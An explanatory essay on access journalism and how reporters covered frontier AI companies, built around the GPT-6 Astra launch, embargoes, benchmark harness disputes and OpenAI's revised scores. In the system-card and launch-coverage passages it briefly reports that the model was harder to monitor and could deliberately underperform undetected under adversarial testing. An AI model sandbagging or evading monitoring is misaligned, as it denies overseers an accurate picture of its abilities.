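# Press scrutiny of frontier AI companies and the risk of access journalism

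## How AI companies' claims become news

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They sell these models and also provide most of what the public learns about them, including what a new model can do, how dangerous it might be and how the company tested it. Reporters turn the companies' claims into news, often within minutes. For their stories, they usually want things that only the company can supply, such as an hour with its chief scientist or a few days with the model before anyone else has it.

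Access journalism is reporting that depends on, and may be shaped by, continued contact with powerful people. The main concern is that a reporter who embarrasses a company may not get its next briefing, and may write the current story with that in mind. Accountability reporting examines the conduct of powerful institutions, usually through documents, outsiders and dissenting insiders, so the reporter has less to lose if an institution objects to the coverage. One reporter can do both kinds of work in the same week. The media critic Dean Starkman used these terms to explain what business reporters missed before the 2008 financial crisis.

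Reporters also get information from inside a company in two ways. One is granted access, which means the interviews, briefings, visits or early product use that a company gives and can withdraw. The other is insider sources, who are current or former staff who talk to reporters without the company's permission. It is much harder for a company to stop former staff from talking than to cancel an interview.

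### The tools of company press relations

A company's main press tool for a model launch is the embargo, under which reporters receive information early and agree to publish nothing before a set time. Reporters get some hours to read the material and ask questions, and the company gets a burst of stories in the same minute, all based on its own documents. Some embargoes also forbid reporters to show the material to outside experts, so the first stories can't include an informed second opinion.

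In an exclusive, a company gives a story or an interview to only one outlet. The outlet attracts readers with something its rivals don't have, while the company gets prominent treatment and chooses who asks the questions. In a background briefing, staff explain something on condition that reporters do not name them. This can help reporters understand a technical subject, but it also lets a company circulate a claim that nobody has to answer for later.

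Early access to a model raises the question of who is chosen to receive it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI companies, complained on the day of the launch described below that "enthusiasts got an advance look; skeptics did not". He was not dismissing the model, which he called impressive in the same post, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026).

AI companies also present their claims to reporters at press events. A writer for the newsletter Spitfire News described getting into an OpenAI briefing for New York media without an invitation. Most guests were reporters and editors from mainstream outlets. The writer said large technology companies like to serve lobster rolls and provide an open bar at such events. The writer also sensed that many reporters doubted the product, while people with more editorial power had accepted OpenAI's account of it. This is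 one person's impression, but if it is right, some of the pressure to write favorably comes from reporters' own editors, and ending the access granted by companies would not reduce that pressure.

### Three kinds of claim, and what it takes to check them

A capability claim is a statement about what a model can do. A reporter can in principle check one by trying the model, but only if the company has released it. When Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries* that OpenAI was holding back a model called GPT-6.1, no outsider could run the model to see how serious the worries were.

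Companies usually support capability claims with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score and compare models. One of them is ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize foundation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so the model has to explore, work out the goal and plan its moves. Humans can solve all of the games. A score also depends on the harness, the software around the model that determines which tools it can use and what it remembers between moves, and the same model can get very different scores in two harnesses. ARC Prize spent about $26,000 on a single run, and few newsrooms would spend that much to check one number in a story.

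A safety claim is a statement about a model's risks, its safeguards, or how the company tests and governs it. Outsiders can check some of these claims on a released model, for instance by trying to get it to answer requests it is meant to refuse. Others rest on records that only the company holds. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from the company's internal coding work, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as the previous model. To check that, a reporter would need the tasks, the rule for raising a flag and the flagged cases. A reporter with only the overview can still attribute the figure to OpenAI.

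Companies make such claims at greater length in a system card, the document they publish with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers topics including the model's training, its resistance to manipulation and its behaviour with users under 18. OpenAI also disclosed unfavourable findings there, including that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor and that under adversarial testing the model could deliberately underperform without detection. But the company writes the card, picks the tests and decides how much detail to give about them.

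Commercial claims concern revenue, customers, users and costs, and reporters need a company's accounts to check them. A company with publicly traded shares has to publish audited accounts. A private company can choose which figures to release, so reporters have to rely on investors, leaked documents and the company itself. In practice, commercial claims overlap with other kinds of claim, since a high benchmark score also helps a company win customers and recruit engineers.

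### One launch, from briefing to headline

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Weeks earlier, after its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, OpenAI published a post arguing that two settings would triple its scores. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next. The other summarised old material that the official harness discarded. The Decoder reported ARC Prize's reply that it leaves out provider-specific settings so that models compete on equal terms. Both sides had a point, and anyone covering AI could have known before Astra's release that an ARC-AGI-3 score means little without the name of the harness.

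*OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* (Fried, 2026), published by Axios on 1 September, reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full hacking abilities. The story's timestamp is eight seconds after 4 p.m. Eastern time, which suggests an embargo. OpenAI had determined that Astra met the "critical" threshold in its risk framework, meaning that the model could find and exploit unknown security flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI and its testers had the evidence for this, while reporters could read the framework but not test the model.

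On the day of the launch, OpenAI held a closed briefing for reporters. It had sent them materials in advance, including an embargoed draft of its announcement with a score of 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the session by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, has no agreed test. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, while ARC Prize defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Brockman let his listeners decide whether Astra qualified. At that point, reporters had the executives' answers, the company's figures and a video demonstration.

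The embargo evidently ended at 2 p.m. VentureBeat published *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) twelve seconds after the hour. Seven seconds later, Axios published *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), with the same quotation in its headline. OpenAI published its own announcement shortly after two but then withdrew it, and almost two hours passed before most people could open it. For much of the afternoon, readers had the news stories but could not readily compare them with the announcement.

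Both reporters qualified the company's claims. Franzen warned that the 98.6% came from OpenAI's own harness and that the scores of other models might not be comparable. Fried cautioned that Astra's performance in real work remained to be seen. Fried also covered the decline in monitorability and quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, from the briefing on what the company would have to do about it. A reporter excluded from the briefing could have read about the decline in the system card but would have had nobody to question about it.

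ARC Prize published its own results the same day. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. This was the only headline figure that a body outside OpenAI had verified by evening. Hardly anyone could try the model, because access went first to business customers in a restricted programme called Daybreak. Schoon (2026) noted the limit in the headline of *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, 'the world’s most intelligent and aligned model'*, adding "that you can't use just yet". Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported that paying ChatGPT users were still waiting when Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised for the rollout.

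The phrase in Schoon's headline came from OpenAI. *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* presents the model as the most intelligent and aligned in the world, "aligned" meaning roughly that it does what its users and makers intend. Calling it the most aligned is a safety claim about every rival model, but the seven points of OpenAI's safety overview compare Astra only with the company's earlier models. A reporter with no access to the company could have noticed this on the day of the announcement by reading both texts.

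Headlines that evening differed considerably. *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (Ruberry, 2026) left AGI out of its headline. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) said near the top that the company was not officially calling the model AGI and that its president was giving a personal view. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) cited The Washington Post for Brockman's statement to reporters that the US government had reviewed the model and asked for no changes. It added that the review scheme is voluntary and expressly disclaims any power to clear a model in advance. Constantin could check this in a public document without relying on OpenAI's goodwill.

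The most searching story of the launch appeared in Fortune the next day. For *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several scores had changed after publication. Astra's reported hallucination rate, a measure of how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The mathematics score that OpenAI listed for Fable 5.1, a model from its rival Anthropic, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then rose to 83%. Some other changes favoured Anthropic. OpenAI replied that most test results vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact setup, and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the data company Snorkel AI, also considered late changes normal. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more critical. They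 told Forlini that the system card did not even give the number of items in the hallucination test, so outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had corrected an error or rerun the test to get a better score.

One of the changes, from 98.6% in the embargoed draft to 99.99% in the live post, has a fairly innocent possible explanation. ARC Prize's table lists 98.6% for the adapter at the model's maximum reasoning effort and 99.9% at "high" effort, two levels lower, so OpenAI had probably swapped one real run for a better one. OpenAI states in its small print that it reports the maximum score at any effort level. Forlini could compare the two versions because Fortune had been given access to the draft, while the rest of her evidence was in a public web archive.

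The worst error of the week was comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, as many outlets did, although the first figure came from the adapter and the second from the standard harness. The proper comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still an enormous jump. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains this and acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage made the mistake. It also cites the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose general index put Astra level with the model it replaced and five points behind Fable 5.1.

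Corrections to the safety material came more slowly. On 9 September OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings. On 22 September it revised Astra's results on a set of health questions because it had misconfigured the test. Readers of the card on launch day could not have detected that error from the published numbers.

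### A question that evidence can answer

Critics of access journalism claim that reporters would cover a company's statements differently if they didn't need the company's goodwill. One way to test this is to take a single company claim, compare reports on it by people who depend on the company with reports by people who don't, and check both against what later came to light.

The Astra launch shows how hard it is to compare reporting by journalists with and without access. Franzen had the briefing and the advance materials and got the harness problem right within seconds of the embargo lifting. The Next Web, which relied on another outlet for Brockman's remarks, missed the problem at first and then explained it better than most. A handful of stories can't settle the question, and companies choose whom they brief. If they favour specialists, briefed reporters may do well because they know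 the subject, and a simple comparison would overstate the benefit of access. The comparison also leaves out stories that reporters decided not to pursue, including any they dropped for fear of losing access.

Any comparison of coverage should measure accuracy, and hostility is a poor measure of that. A sceptic who dismissed the 99.9% score as invented would have been wrong, since ARC Prize obtained the same figure. A reporter who compared it with 7.8% without mentioning the harness was also wrong, in a way that favoured OpenAI. An accurate story that afternoon would have given the score with its test conditions, attributed the talk of AGI to Brockman personally, and told readers that almost nobody outside OpenAI could yet use the model.

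## The case against reliance on executives, and the case for it

### Private information and favourable treatment

In 2003 the economists Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales argued that reporters give companies favourable coverage in return for private information. Reporters want information before their rivals get it, and executives control much of the information worth having. The exchange doesn't require an explicit deal, because both sides can see that a reporter who covers one announcement favourably tends to hear about the next one early.

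Readers can hardly tell when a reporter softens coverage in return for access to executives. Printing a falsehood for a company would risk exposure, but leaving out an unflattering paragraph or picking the gentler of two fair headlines carries very little risk.

Such rewards date back at least to the early years of The Wall Street Journal and Forbes, when reporters on cosy terms with board members got scoops about acquisitions, Hamza Shaban wrote in a review of Dean Starkman's history of the financial press. *What has become of business journalism?* (Roush, 2014) reprints the passage along with Starkman's explanation that access reporting is friendly in tone because it relies on executives' candour. Even without any threat, a reporter who relies on interviews has a practical reason to seem sympathetic, because an executive who expects a hostile article says little. After some years, the reporter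 may no longer be pretending. In *Who Sets the Narrative of Public Life* (2026), which introduces a Columbia Journalism Review issue on access, the sports journalist Jemele Hill recalls asking for a different beat after six years with the same college teams because she feared she was getting too chummy with them. In the same issue, the author Michael Wolff says he doesn't think a reporter can be too close.

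One objection to the exchange argument is that readers would notice. A reporter known for flattering companies loses her audience, and companies then have little reason to brief her. Eraslan and Özertürk (2016), in *Information Gatekeeping, Access Control and Media Bias*, a draft they marked as preliminary, worked out when the exchange can continue despite this. In their model, an incumbent politician decides whether to admit a journalist before each of two elections. If he does, both of them learn whether he is competent on the main issue of the day. The journalist always reports good news truthfully, so her only choice is whether to publish bad news. An honest journalist publishes it, a corrupt one hides it, and a strategic one does whatever brings her the most readers over both periods. Neither the politician nor the public knows which type she is. The public also gets its own signal,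 which is right with a probability between one half and one.

The incumbent gains from a favourable report only if voters believe it over their own contrary signal, so he needs a journalist who has a reputation for honesty but will bury bad news. He therefore gives a journalist access only if the public thinks her honest enough and he privately thinks her corrupt enough. Eraslan and Özertürk call the result a double reputation equilibrium. A strategic journalist can meet both requirements by hiding bad news in the first period, because the incumbent knows exactly what she left out while the public has only a hint. They find four conditions for this equilibrium: politicians are more likely to be incompetent than competent, the public starts with enough trust in journalists, there is enough suspicion that some journalists are corrupt, and people can learn little from other sources.

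AI companies don't stand for election, but the condition about other sources still applies fairly well to them. Once a model is on sale, thousands of people can find a weakness that a reporter left out, and her reputation suffers. But when a safety claim rests on the company's internal records, readers have almost no independent information about it. So if the exchange argument is right, its effects should be larger for safety claims than for claims about what a released model can do.

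### Inflated claims without any exchange

A company's exaggerations can reach the public through a reporter who owes the company no favors. Goldman, Martel and Schneemeier (2022) built a model to study this in *A theory of financial media*. They acknowledged evidence that journalists sometimes pander to companies, but left this out of the model and assumed that the journalist cares only about helping her readers trade shares profitably.

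In the model, a manager learns whether his company's prospects are good or bad, each with probability one half. If they are good, he announces so. If they are bad, he tries to make them look good and succeeds with probability *m*, which depends on how hard he tries. A good announcement therefore comes from a good company with probability 1/2 and from a disguised bad one with probability *m*/2. A reader who sees one should put the chance that it is true at

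(1/2) / (1/2 + *m*/2) = 1/(1 + *m*).

The chance is about 67% if the manager disguises half of the bad results and 50% if he disguises all of them, in which case the reader has learned nothing.

The journalist sees the announcement but not the truth behind it. She reports it if the expected benefit to her readers exceeds the value of the other story she could have written. She is more likely to report bad news than good, because no manager fakes bad news. Her coverage also gives the manager more reason to exaggerate, since it brings in traders he can mislead. Share prices are still closer to the companies' true value on average, because she skips the less useful announcements and her readers discount the rest. When Goldman and colleagues extend the model so that she can investigate and sometimes catch a disguised result, the manager exaggerates less but doesn't stop.

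Under this model, tone is an unreliable sign of access journalism. A reporter with no favours to repay can still publish exaggerated claims, and one who has merely worked out which announcements to trust can produce a run of negative stories. Teaching reporters to check announcements would help with the inflated ones, while keeping reporters away from executives would not. However, the model assumes that readers are fully rational and know how much to discount claims, which is probably untrue of someone reading about an unfamiliar AI benchmark.

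### How dependence can change coverage

Critics of reliance on executives most often mention self-censorship. Editor & Publisher, a trade magazine, quotes a description of its everyday form, in which journalists trade "a present good for a future good" to avoid alienating a source they may need later. By that description, the practice becomes access journalism once it interferes with telling the truth. Reporters have to judge for themselves when that happens, and they benefit from judging leniently. Reporters new to a beat also feel the pressure. Talking Biz News, a business journalism site, describes how they earn trust by writing up minor appointments, in stories that a former colleague of the writer called "beat sweeteners".

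A company can also get friendly coverage by giving access only to reporters who are already friendly. Steven Levy of Wired, who has covered technology since 1982, told CJR in May 2025 that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, no longer needed outlets that would question him critically. Zuckerberg had recently appeared on a podcast whose host asked him where he went to college. Such a host may be sincere, and no rule about newsroom independence would catch the problem.

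Control of timing matters most when the news is bad. A company that expects an embarrassing story to come out can give it first to an outlet it trusts, which then sets the tone for the others. Talking Biz News saw a benefit in this when the outlet is The Wall Street Journal, whose reporters know a company's history well enough to put the news in context. Each time, though, other reporters lose a little influence.

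Framing is a subtler problem, and access explains only part of it. Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what’s happening* cites the researcher Felix Simon, who said that journalists tend to take AI developers' claims at face value, and the journalism professor Marisa Porto, who said that outlets rarely go back to see whether a product worked as described. A reporter working only from a press release can make both mistakes. In a briefing, the reporter also hears an executive explain why the announcement matters before hearing anyone else's explanation, and takes the story's vocabulary from it.

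The last channel of influence is other reporters, who see what happened to a colleague and adjust. Edward Niedermeyer, who has written about Tesla since 2008, says in CJR's *One Company, One Beat* that Tesla published a blog post attacking him after he questioned its battery-swap programme in 2015. An anonymous source told him that Elon Musk had drafted the post himself, and Niedermeyer took it as the signal for a wave of abuse on social media. Anyone else covering Tesla could read the post, which made it a stronger warning than a quiet refusal to return one reporter's calls, since colleagues may never hear of that.

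### A worked example of the cost of a critical story

Suppose access to a company is worth 10 units a year to a reporter, counting everything she and her outlet get from it, and she discounts each further year by a factor of 0.8. The access is then worth 10 this year, 8 next year, 6.4 the year after, and so on, for a total of 10/(1 − 0.8), or 50. If a critical story carries a 30% chance of losing access for good, the expected loss is 0.3 × 50, or 15. She will run it only if it is worth at least 15 more to her than the softer story she could write instead.

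The figures are invented, and no reporter does this sum. It is useful for showing what would make her bolder or more timid.

| Situation | Value of the access at risk | Added chance of losing it | Extra value the critical story needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 50 | 30% | 15 |
| The company relents after three years | 24.4 | 30% | 7.3 |
| Insider sources could replace 60% of what access provides | 20 | 30% | 6 |
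| The company badly needs publicity | 50 | 10% | 5 |
| The company can easily reach the public by itself | 50 | 60% | 30 |
| Rivals are eager to take her place | 50 | 50% | 25 |

Competition between outlets can discourage or encourage critical stories. The table shows the discouraging case, in which a company can easily drop one reporter because five others want the interview. But the risk that a rival will publish first can encourage a reporter to run a story. For example, a critical story worth 12 to a reporter would not run in the starting case. If a rival is about to publish the same story and she would lose 5 by coming second, running it is worth 17 to her, so she runs it. Competition should therefore help most with stories that several reporters are close to getting, and least with those that only one has found.

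A young company looking for investors and staff may put up with a good deal of criticism because it needs publicity. A famous one has less reason to, and OpenAI now owns a technology podcast, TBPN, as The Nation (2026) reported. Semafor's *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* reported that OpenAI and its allies had come to be seen as more aggressive towards critics and the media. It cited one observer who contrasted a reflective interview Sam Altman gave in 2021 with a combative one in 2025. If that impression is right, reporters are probably more likely to lose access after a critical story than they used to be.

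The 30% is the risk that the critical story adds to the risk the reporter already runs. If a company is likely to shut her out whatever she writes, holding back gains her little. If the softer story carried a 20% chance of exclusion and the critical story 30%, the critical story would add only ten percentage points and would have to be worth just 5 more. A company that punishes reporters at random, or refuses access to everyone, gives them less reason to censor themselves than one that reliably rewards favourable coverage.

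The sum counts only what the reporter and her outlet gain. A story about a badly designed safety test might matter enormously to the public and still be worth only 12 to the outlet, because few people would click on it. Dropping it is a sensible decision for the reporter, which is why critics don't think better personal ethics would solve the problem. The sum also covers only self-censorship. A company that picks its interviewers and chooses when to release bad news would get some benefit even if no reporter censored herself.

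### Insider sources

Critics of granted access want reporters to use insider sources more. A press office can't withdraw these sources, though a company can frighten those it still employs.

Reporters who specialise in a single company rely heavily on frustrated insiders. Caroline O'Donovan, who covered Amazon for The Washington Post, told CJR that the company had a well-documented history of retaliating against employees who leak. She looked for groups of staff with specific frustrations and met them in person, because in her experience people are less honest over the phone. Dana Priest, also of the Post, spent nearly two years on a series about secret counterterrorism units. CJR's *Access Isn't Everything* (2026) recounts that officials frustrated by the wasted money let her see things inside buildings she was not supposed to enter. Both methods are slow, which matters to an outlet that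 needs a story about a new model the same day.

In the same article, Michael Rezendes, who was on the Boston Globe team that exposed sexual abuse in the Catholic Church, says more bluntly that investigative journalism has "almost nothing to do with access journalism". The cardinal of Boston refused to meet the team or even look at faxed questions, and he resigned within the year. The example is powerful, but the team had evidence from survivors, their lawyers and court records, all of it outside the institution. AI companies hold most of the records behind their safety tests, so a reporter needs either the company's cooperation or someone willing to break its rules.

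Insiders have their own motives, too. A former employee may have a grievance or own shares in a competitor, and a reporter who depends on one faction in a company can end up protecting it. The Information, a technology news site, has warned of stories in which the anonymous sources are company representatives who want to plant an item without having it traced to the company. Such a source looks independent to readers, but the company has granted the access. Readers can't tell the difference unless the reporter explains why the source was willing to talk.

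### The defenders' case

Levy gave CJR one of the fullest defences of access by an AI reporter. OpenAI and Anthropic had both let him in for long profiles. "They want their stories told", he said, and he thought it was in their interest to admit a journalist, up to a point, because they were involved in something pretty scary. At Anthropic he sat in on meetings and interviewed the chief executive, Dario Amodei, several times. He believed his reputation for fairness had helped him get in, and he tells companies where he is going with a story.

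In return for access, Levy gives a company a fair hearing and lets it tell its story, but he also talks to outsiders and critics. He wants the resulting article to record who the company's people are and how they work, rather than deliver a verdict, so that critics can later point to what an executive told him. An on-the-record interview can then show that a company made a promise it later abandoned, though the executive may not have intended that use.

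Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, says in *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay* that he treats Altman like the head of a public company, which for him means that anyone can read the transcript. Readers can then judge the questions as well as the answers. Publishing a transcript does little to prevent soft questions, but it stops a reporter from leaving out an awkward reply.

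Levy also thinks that visits turn up things nobody would know to ask about. He went to Anthropic without planning to write much about how staff used Claude, the company's own model. But Claude came up in meeting after meeting, almost as another employee, and its use became a theme of the article. On hype, he said he didn't need a publicist to tell him that large language models were a big deal, because he could use them himself. This is a good answer for claims about capability, but a reporter learns much less from using a chatbot about how its maker decides that it is safe to release.

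For a profile of Microsoft, Levy asked for interviews about anticompetitive behaviour that regulators were examining, and the company still took part. The article was mostly about Microsoft's success, and he thought the balance gave "the whole package credibility". That remark is less comfortable to read alongside Eraslan and Özertürk's model, in which a reporter's credibility is what makes her worth giving access to. Nothing suggests that Levy buried anything, but a company that wants a believable success story has good reason to choose a reporter like him and accept a few critical paragraphs.

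Levy's experience with Facebook complicates both cases. Zuckerberg cooperated with Levy's book about the company. Afterwards Facebook told Levy that he had done a fair job and that "no one will ever get this access again". Five years later he hadn't interviewed Zuckerberg again, although the two had exchanged friendly texts. Fairness did not preserve his access, and he evidently hadn't written the book in a way that would. The remark suggests that a company can regret openness even when it has no complaint about the result, in which case a reporter can do little to avoid being shut out.

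Defenders also say that access prevents errors, since a company can correct a wrong date or a misread test before publication. Jesse Eisinger, an editor at the investigative outlet ProPublica, told CJR that people who expect the worst from his reporters often respond once they see a solid set of facts, if only to add context or correct mistakes. Brooks Barnes, who covers Disney for The New York Times, tells the company that a story is coming and that he would love to hear its side, but never asks whether it will cooperate. Reporters can get corrections this way without a standing relationship, but they must assemble the facts first, and there is seldom time for that on the afternoon of a model launch.

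### How OpenAI treated Karen Hao

Karen Hao was a junior reporter at MIT Technology Review when her editor suggested a profile of OpenAI, then a little-known non-profit. She spent three days there in 2019 and later described the visit on stage to Cadwalladr (2026), in *‘It’s not progress, and we can stop it’*. OpenAI presented itself as transparent, so she was surprised by how tightly staff controlled what she saw and whom she met. At her first meeting she asked Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, why anyone should spend billions on this particular problem. She considered it a softball question, but Brockman paused for about 12 seconds.

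Her profile appeared in 2020 and described a gap between OpenAI's public values and its conduct. She thought she had been quite nice to the company, but she said it then blacklisted her from interviewing anyone there. She later learned of an email in which Altman, in her paraphrase, told staff that the profile was bad and would affect fundraising, but that a public fight would only draw more attention to it. If she has the email right, OpenAI cut her off even though it cared a good deal about coverage at the time. It also did so quietly, which fits badly with the idea that a company excludes one reporter to frighten the rest.

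Hao was alarmed and wondered whether she had misunderstood her job. Her mentors told her not to play "the access game", because another door would always open. In effect, she learned that the consequences of a critical story could be milder than they looked, but she learned this only after she had faced them.

In Singju Post's transcript of her 2025 interview with Democracy Now!, Hao says that OpenAI refused to talk to her for three years. She describes what followed in a Mashable interview, *‘Empire of AI’ author on OpenAI’s cult of AGI* (2025). When she began her book *Empire of AI*, she told OpenAI that she would be critical but would let it challenge her criticisms, and OpenAI said it would cooperate. She negotiated with its communications team for almost six months, and because of those talks she hesitated to contact people inside the company. She began to wonder whether the offer was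 meant to limit how many people she approached. When time ran short, she wrote to staff directly, and OpenAI withdrew.

Hao says she is guessing that OpenAI withdrew because the emails annoyed it and it had other books to choose from. Altman posted before publication that the company had taken part in only two books, and complained that some people were intent on twisting things. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the mere prospect of interviews had held back Hao, who already knew what exclusion was like. Defenders say that granted access leads to insider sources, and no doubt it often does, but for those months the prospect of it had the opposite effect on her.

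Hao at first found the withdrawal disheartening because it would be harder to represent OpenAI's perspective accurately. In hindsight she called it a blessing that made her report more aggressively. She interviewed over 250 people for the book. Cadwalladr suggested to her that being cut off was the best thing that could have happened. Hao said access journalism was still hugely prevalent because many publications depend on scoops for traffic and subscriptions.

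Even so, some of Hao's own evidence supports the defenders. She could only have seen Brockman's pause and the restrictions on her movements from inside OpenAI, which had invited her. She had also assumed that talk of AI saving or destroying humanity was rhetoric that helped sales. But while working on the book, she met people whose voices quivered when they spoke about the danger, and she concluded that some of them believed what they said. A reporter who never meets anyone at these companies could easily misjudge their motives, though reporters can arrange such meetings without the press office.

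### Two books on the same company

OpenAI did cooperate with *The Optimist*, Keach Hagey's biography of Altman. It came out at about the same time as Hao's book, and both cover the board's brief removal of Altman in 2023. The two books are about as close as AI journalism has come to offering accounts of the same events with and without a company's cooperation.

Hagey's and Hao's books largely agree on the facts. Transformer's *Book Review* found that Hao corroborated virtually everything in Hagey's book and often expanded on it, including on Altman's dishonesty towards board members. Cooperation evidently did not stop Hagey from reporting damaging material. Platformer's *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI* credited her book with the most thorough explanation of the firing up to then. The two books differ more in their judgements. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s Sam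 Altman is a visionary with a trustworthiness problem*, Hagey explained away some of Altman's behaviour as an aversion to conflict and a habit of moving fast that is common in Silicon Valley.

Critics would call that a sign of access, but it could equally be the considered opinion of someone who had heard Altman's side. OpenAI also knew Hao's earlier work when it decided which authors to help, so the two writers may have differed in outlook before either conducted an interview. In a 2026 interview with The Verge, *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, the investigative reporter Ronan Farrow praised both writers' work but said the public had still lacked a definitive understanding of the evidence behind the firing.

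Hao's book, *Empire of AI*, contained one serious error. According to an encyclopedia entry on the book, she acknowledged in November 2025 that a unit conversion mistake had led her to overestimate the water use of a data centre in Chile by a factor of 1,000. Andy Masley and other outsiders had checked the figures. A company fact-checker might have caught the mistake before publication, but so might anyone who checked the conversion against the source document, so the error is weak evidence that cooperation prevents mistakes.

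### What each side predicts

If the critics are right, reporters with access should make errors that mostly favour the company, and many of these should be omissions, such as a known weakness left out of the article. Reporters who lose access should become more critical of the company and more accurate. The bias from access should be strongest for safety claims that nobody outside the company can check, and weakest where reporters have many insider sources. Rival reporters who learn that someone has been shut out should become more cautious.

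If defenders of access are right, reporters who have it should make fewer mistakes of every kind, including mistakes that hurt the company. Their articles should also contain statements that critics later use against the executives who made them. A reporter who loses access should become harder on the company but less accurate, through ignorance or perhaps resentment. On both views, losing access makes a reporter's tone harsher, so tone alone can't show which is right. Goldman and colleagues' model adds the possibility that access makes little difference. In that case, inflated claims would appear about equally in the work of reporters with and without access, and skill at checking would explain most of the gap between good and bad coverage.

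Since companies choose whom to admit, the fairer test is to follow the same reporter before and after a change in access. The test is better still if the change has nothing to do with what the reporter wrote, as when a company shuts everyone out at once. Facebook's announcement to Levy is close to that case, if the company kept to it. Coverage of Facebook should have become more accurate afterwards if the critics are right, and less accurate if the defenders are.

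## The case that money, ownership and expertise matter more

Critics and defenders of access both think it has large effects on coverage. A third view is that interviews and briefings hardly matter. An outlet may earn money from an AI company, sue one or be owned by one, and its reporter may have an hour to explain a test she has never seen before. If those conditions are enough to produce friendly or careless stories, ending every interview and briefing would barely change coverage.

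If money, ownership and expertise matter more than access, slant should vary with an outlet's income and owners, and should appear even in articles by staff who never meet an executive. Mistakes should be more common when deadlines are short and reporters lack training. Nearly all the good measurements come from other industries, so the case depends on how well they apply to AI.

### Licensing deals and lawsuits

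In a typical licensing deal, an AI company pays a publisher to use its articles, often as reference material for a chatbot's answers, and lets the publisher build products with its technology. *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a tracker from the trade site Everything-PR, listed more than 40 such deals as of 26 November 2026, with OpenAI, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft among the buyers. OtterlyAI and PressRanger's *AI Licensing Deals Study* (2026) had already counted 91 by August, so neither total is very reliable. The largest deal is between OpenAI and News Corp, which owns The Wall Street Journal, and is reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. By June 2025 OpenAI had also signed deals with the Associated Press, the Financial Times, Vox Media, The Atlantic, Condé Nast, Axios, The Guardian and The Washington Post, among others. Romero (2025) listed these outlets in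 *The OpenAI-American Media Merger Is Now Complete* and asked whether such outlets could still cover AI without bias.

Other publishers have gone to court. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) counted around a dozen claims against OpenAI since the end of 2023, led by The New York Times, and around six against the AI search company Perplexity, with CNN the latest plaintiff. By November, Everything-PR's list of plaintiffs also included USA Today Co. The Reuters Institute notes that publishers occasionally both sue AI companies and sign deals with them. The Brazilian newspaper Folha settled its suit against OpenAI by signing a deal with it, and The New York Times signed an AI deal with another company while suing OpenAI.

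A deal could affect a story without anyone giving an order. An editor who knows that the contract comes up for renewal next year may ask for one more source on a damaging story and none on a flattering one. A lawsuit can create the opposite incentive. In their amended complaint, the Daily News (2026) and other local papers accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of taking journalists' work "without any regard for the efforts" of those who produce it. A reporter at one of these papers who covers a new OpenAI model works for a company that would benefit if OpenAI looked bad.

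No published study seems to have measured whether either kind of tie changes how an outlet covers AI companies. OtterlyAI and PressRanger instead studied how chatbots cite publishers, and found that news pages from publishers with an OpenAI deal received 48% more citations in ChatGPT than pages from those without one. ChatGPT might well have cited many of these publishers without a deal. But if the deals do bring citations, a publisher that falls out with OpenAI risks losing readers as well as fees.

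The few examples don't show obvious favouritism. Axios has a deal that gives OpenAI access to part of its archive and helps pay for Axios' expansion into new cities. Axios disclosed the deal at the end of *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) and said it has editorial independence. In its launch story on GPT-6 Astra, it still reported that the model had become harder to monitor. That is some evidence against crude influence, but it can't reveal stories that nobody assigned. A better test would compare an outlet's coverage of OpenAI before and after it signed a deal with its coverage of AI companies that pay it nothing.

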